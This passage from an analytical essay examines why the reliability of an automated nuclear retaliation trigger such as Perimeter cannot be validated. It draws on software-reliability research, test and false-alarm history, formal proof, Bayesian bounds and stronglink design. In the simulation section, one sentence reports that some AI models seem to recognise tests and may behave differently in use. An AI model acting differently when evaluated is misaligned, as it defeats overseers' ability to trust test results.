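The true rate may be far lower than the bound, which is not an estimate. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such effects seem more common than they are.

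Forty years probably also overstates the evidence, because only time when the system was armed counts fully. If Soviet and Russian leaders have armed it for a total of 30 days, the bound is one false activation per ten armed days. Major changes to the equipment also make the old record weaker evidence. Colonel Andreyev's account suggests that the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen began full combat duty with new control equipment in 2023. If so, that equipment has run for about three years, and its bound is one false activation a year.

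### What engineers learned from aircraft and reactors

The aviation industry faced this problem when airliners began to depend on software. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once:

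| Copies running at the same time | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing ten thousand copies of a retaliation trigger would provide plenty of evidence about faulty circuits, but less about false alarms caused by outside events, because all the copies would record the same earthquakes, meteors and power cuts.

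Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. In data from six programs, the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued to the required rate, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later correction takes longer to reach and improves the program less. After 40 failures in tests of one command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults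 each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Airliners carry passengers without meeting this standard of proof, but the standard is more reasonable for a retaliation system, whose first error might start a nuclear war. Littlewood and Strigini report that the certification guidelines for airliners asked for good engineering practice and set no numerical limit for software errors, because no method could confirm one. Airliners then accumulate evidence in service. Ten thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year reach a billion hours in about 33 years, and engineers can correct the faults that accidents reveal.

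British nuclear regulators did not let anyone assume, under their guidelines, that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have separate safeguards.

### No real attacks to learn from

The rule of three gives a bound on false activations because every quiet armed day is a small piece of evidence, but those days provide no direct evidence about missed activations. To show with 95 percent confidence that a trigger catches at least 90 percent of decapitating attacks, observers would need to see it catch 29 in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05, and there are no such attacks to observe.

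Nuclear tests can partly substitute for a real attack in validating the trigger. The Soviet Union carried out its last atmospheric test in 1962, twelve years before it began developing Perimeter. Its later underground tests could have tested the system's seismometers, but a well-contained underground explosion produces no visible fireball and hardly any blast in the air. None of these tests destroyed a government's communications.

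### How anyone could show that the asteroid criterion was met

The Soviet designers' asteroid criterion for unauthorised launches was extremely strict. Khromov described it to Podvig in a 2002 interview, but Podvig reports no figure. Hellman puts the chance of an asteroid impact that would cause human extinction at around one in 100 million a year. Confirming that unauthorised launches are that rare would take 300 million years without one. An asteroid a kilometre across, large enough to disrupt the climate worldwide, strikes about once in 500,000 years. Confirming that rate for unauthorised launches would take 1.5 million years without one.

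The designers could only have reached such a number by calculation. Suppose an unauthorised launch requires four safeguards to fail in the same year, and each fails in one year out of 100. If the failures are independent, all four will fail in the same year once in 100 million years on average. Testing 100 copies of each safeguard for three years without a failure would be enough to support the one-in-100 figure, so the calculation seems to replace 300 million years of observation with three.

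All of that saving comes from assuming that the safeguards fail independently. If one event could defeat all four safeguards once in 10,000 years, the true risk would be about 10,000 times the calculated one, and three years of tests would almost certainly not reveal it. People are a likely common cause of failure. According to Podvig, the designers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision, but officers who share a commander or a mistaken belief do not act independently.

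The criterion may still have been useful, because a designer who takes it seriously will reject any arrangement that lets one broken part or one disloyal officer launch a missile. But it covers only launches that nobody authorised, so it does not limit false activations.

### What the 1984 exercise tested

The Soviet exercise of 13 November 1984 is the best public evidence that Perimeter works. The following table compares it, as Blair describes it, with a real activation:

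| Step in a real activation | What happened in the exercise |
|---|---|
| Leaders arm the system | The General Staff sent the arming message from a simulated war room |
| Sensors detect nuclear explosions | No nuclear weapon exploded |
| Equipment finds the line to the General Staff dead | Blair mentions no cut line |
| A radio station orders a command missile to launch | Tested successfully |
| The command missile passes the order to the nuclear forces | Tested successfully with one SS-18 |
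| Missiles receive the order during a nuclear attack | Not tested |

The exercise therefore did not test whether the system could correctly judge that an attack had occurred. Even if someone fed artificial sensor signals into the equipment, the exercise would have shown only that the equipment responds to those signals.

Other tests also concerned the hardware and the delivery of orders. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* reports that in ground tests at Kharkov, Arzamas and the Novaya Zemlya test site, the equipment kept working under nuclear effects stronger than its specification required. The claim is plausible, but the public record is unreliable even on simple points. Blair identifies the command missile in the 1984 exercise as an SS-20, a mobile type, while Military Review names the 15A11, a converted silo-based missile.

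The Soviet Union reportedly test-launched the command missile seven times between 1979 and 1986. Six launches succeeded and one partly succeeded. If the partial success is counted as a failure, these results rule out only failure rates above about 52 percent. The true rate was probably much lower, and a country can launch several command missiles at once. But a handful of full-scale tests can prove little, even about the part of the system that is easiest to test.

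Russia continues to hold such exercises. On 30 October 2015 it tested its command system by launching missiles from platforms including two submarines, a land-based launcher and bombers. These exercises can reveal a broken transmitter or an untrained crew, but everyone involved in ordering the launches already knows that there has been no attack.

### Tests that caused alarms

More realistic tests would provide better evidence, but they can also cause the error they are meant to rule out. Three false missile alarms in the late 1970s began this way. The first, a Soviet alarm in January 1978 about missiles from China, started as a demonstration for a visiting Communist Party official. Calibration work caused the second, in March 1979, and an exercise tape caused the third, at NORAD that November.

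Each time, realistic data entered working equipment without a reliable label showing that it did not come from a real attack. After the NORAD alarm, the United States built a separate facility for testing warning software. A separate copy of the warning system cannot send false alarms to commanders, but its wiring, software version or connections may differ from those of the real system.

A test signal could satisfy the explosion condition while a communications drill satisfies the communications condition. This does nothing while the system is unarmed, but a crisis may begin during a test and lead to the system being armed. The risk grows with the number of tests. Showing an error rate below one in a million takes three million tests without an error. If one test signal in a million reached an armed system by mistake, those tests would send it three false signals on average.

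### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can test sensors, switches and radios in large numbers. If 1,000 sensors run for three years without a false signal, the rule of three puts the rate of false signals below one per sensor every 1,000 years. Such tests measure how often individual parts fail under test conditions. To estimate the reliability of the whole system from these results, engineers must assume they know every way the parts can fail together.

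Long tests may not reveal that an assumption of independent failures is wrong. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on each decision and individually fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who took this result as proof of independence would think the system was over 300 times safer than it was.

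A design bureau's past successes also give little assurance that its next system will work. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in every one of *n* projects. With no other information, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in 12 chance of falling short.

### Simulated attacks

Simulation is the strongest reply to the argument that testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli's enormous estimates of testing time apply to flight-control software, which may make ten decisions a second. If a system makes only one decision a month and testers can simulate each decision in a tenth of a second, confirming the same reliability takes 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because few real-time control systems are so slow.

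Engineers could come close to validating a retaliation trigger before it is needed, since it has to judge only the few events that look like nuclear explosions. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per event could run three million simulated events in three and a half days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more generally that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

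Faster computers do not remove the uncertainty, however. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the problem after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic conclusion still valid. Extensive simulation had become feasible, but confidence in the results now depended more on the test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, and the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. They added that they had never set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

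The harness and the oracle are both weak points when testing a trigger. The harness can produce only events that somebody has imagined. Suppose one in 10,000 real events is of a kind missing from the simulation, and the trigger gets half of those wrong. Its true error rate is then at least one in 20,000, even if it passes three million tests. The oracle has to contain the right answer to each case, and designers may disagree about what that is. If a single foreign missile destroys the General Staff by accident, a test can show that the trigger followed the designers' choice but not that the choice was right.

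A trigger that included a trained model would also have to work on inputs unlike its training data. Some recent AI models show signs of identifying inputs as possible tests, so their behaviour in a test may not reliably predict their behaviour in use.

### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can show that a program follows its specification for every possible input, including combinations that no tester would try. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned in 1993 that such a proof might contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

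Proof-checking software has largely resolved the first doubt, raised in 1993, that no practical problem was yet small and well understood enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a machine-checked proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has nearly 9,000 lines of code, follows its specification. The central logic of a trigger could be much smaller. Yarynich's rule has four yes-or-no terms, and a proof could cover all 16 combinations, along with the timers and the voting between sensors. Such a proof could rule out programming mistakes like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

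The second doubt remains because the proof takes the specification as given. If the rule were bad, the proof would guarantee that the program followed it every time. The proof also assumes that the processor works and that a signal on the "explosion" input means a nuclear weapon has exploded.

### Running the system unarmed

An operator could run the sensors and logic for years with the output disconnected and record each time the system would have activated. This would expose the trigger to real earthquakes, storms and cable faults, and so provide the best available evidence about false activations in peacetime.

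The record is more informative if it includes occasions when only some of the trigger's conditions were falsely met. Suppose that in 40 years the system registers 40 false explosion signals and 400 one-hour outages, but never both at once. The absence of false activations alone gives an upper bound of 0.075 a year. The earlier formula for coincidences uses the counts of both faults and gives a rate of about 0.0023 a year, or one in 440 years. This rate is more than 30 times lower than the bound, but it is correct only if the two kinds of fault are independent.

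The record also has to apply to the conditions in which leaders would arm the system. If a war made false activations 200 times as common, as in the earlier example of damaged communications, the peacetime bound of 0.075 a year would become 15 a year, or more than one in a 30-day war. Forty years of peacetime operation without a false activation would therefore not rule out that the system was likely to activate falsely in its first month of use.

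Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and engineers have no general measure of stress that would let them convert results from one environment to another.

Perimeter may have no such record, because in Thompson's account it monitors its sensors only after a high official has switched it on.

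### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian methods let an engineer combine test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the design. The engineer starts with a prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing the results, and updates it. Littlewood and Strigini give the formula for someone who starts with almost no information and then sees a system run for a time *t₀* without failure:

**probability of a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

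Under this prior, a system that has run for 40 years without a failure has an even chance of running another 40 without one, and a 20 percent chance of failing at least once in the next ten. An engineer would have to observe a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion.

A more confident prior gives a more reassuring result, but most of the confidence comes from the prior, not the test. In one example, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and an engineer concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have put the chance of a million failure-free hours at about 46 percent before the test began, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

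Evidence that a program contains no faults can support stronger claims. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a system has no fault that could cause a false activation, and expects that any such fault would cause one about once in 20 years. Forty years without a false activation would then reduce the engineer's estimate of the probability of a fault from 10 percent to 1.5 percent. If the suspected fault would cause a false activation only once in 1,000 years, the same record would reduce the estimate only to 9.6 percent. Long service can therefore expose a bad system, but it provides little evidence of whether a system is very safe or only fairly safe.

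In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini recommend paying more attention to the probability that software is perfect. That is reasonable for a program whose correct answer is clearly defined. But a trigger that infers an attack from explosions and silence cannot be perfect in this sense, because a real explosion without an attack can produce the same inputs.

### Choosing a signal that accidents rarely produce

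Designers of nuclear warheads face a similar problem, since they cannot test a weapon in every possible fire, crash or lightning strike. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, explain a solution that Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, began to develop in the early 1970s. The weapon contains a safety switch called a stronglink, which must open the way before the weapon can detonate. It responds only to a particular sequence of two kinds of event, A and B:

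1. A person who intends to use the weapon supplies the sequence through an input device.
2. The events travel to the weapon one at a time.
3. The stronglink compares each event with a pattern, typically cut into steel teeth.
4. If the event is correct, the mechanism advances one step. If it is wrong, the mechanism locks in a safe position.
5. Only the complete sequence enables the switch.

A sequence of 24 events, each either A or B, has 2²⁴ possible patterns, or about 17 million. But Spray and Cooper warn against treating an accident as a series of coin tosses. A damaged circuit might send A repeatedly or alternate between A and B, depending on the layout of its wires. Spray and Cooper call this behaviour "unknown and unknowable", and they choose patterns that such a circuit is even less likely to produce than a random source is.

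This makes validation much easier. Engineers still have to test the input device and the stronglink in abnormal conditions, but they do not have to predict what every wire and computer between the two would do in a fire, as long as none of that equipment stores the sequence. *Design for Validation* likewise recommends designing aircraft systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot accurately determine.

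Designers can use this method for the arming message and the launch order, which are artificial signals and can be made long and complex enough that a broken circuit will almost never produce them. The method doesn't work for the evidence of an attack, because nobody can choose how an enemy's warhead will shake the ground, or prevent an earthquake or a terrorist bomb from producing similar readings. Silence is even less suitable, because most communications failures produce it.

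A designer could require a coded message from a living leader who has confirmed the attack. An accident would be very unlikely to produce such a message, but the system would then fail in the case the country built it for, when no leader is left to send one.

### What is impossible and what is only costly

| Claim about the system | Best evidence before a war | Can anyone show it? |
|---|---|---|
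| The equipment survives nuclear effects | Tests of individual parts | Largely, at a high cost |
| The launch order reaches the missiles | Repeated launches and exercises | Largely, at a high cost |
| The program follows its specification | Machine-checked proof | Yes, for a small program |
| False activations are rare in peacetime | Years of unarmed operation | Yes for moderate rates, but not for one in a million a year |
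| False activations are extremely rare in a war | Simulations and peacetime records | No |
| The trigger catches most real decapitations | Simulations | No |

More money would improve the evidence for the first four claims but not for the last two, because the missing evidence is a record of how sensors, communication lines and people behave in a nuclear war. A country could obtain that record only by fighting several such wars, and the results might not apply to the next enemy or the next generation of weapons.

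This does not prove that an automated system would be less reliable than the alternatives. No government has validated the judgement of an officer in a sealed bunker under nuclear attack, or of a president ten minutes after a missile warning. But a government that replaces either of them with a machine cannot cite a measured improvement in wartime reliability to justify the change.
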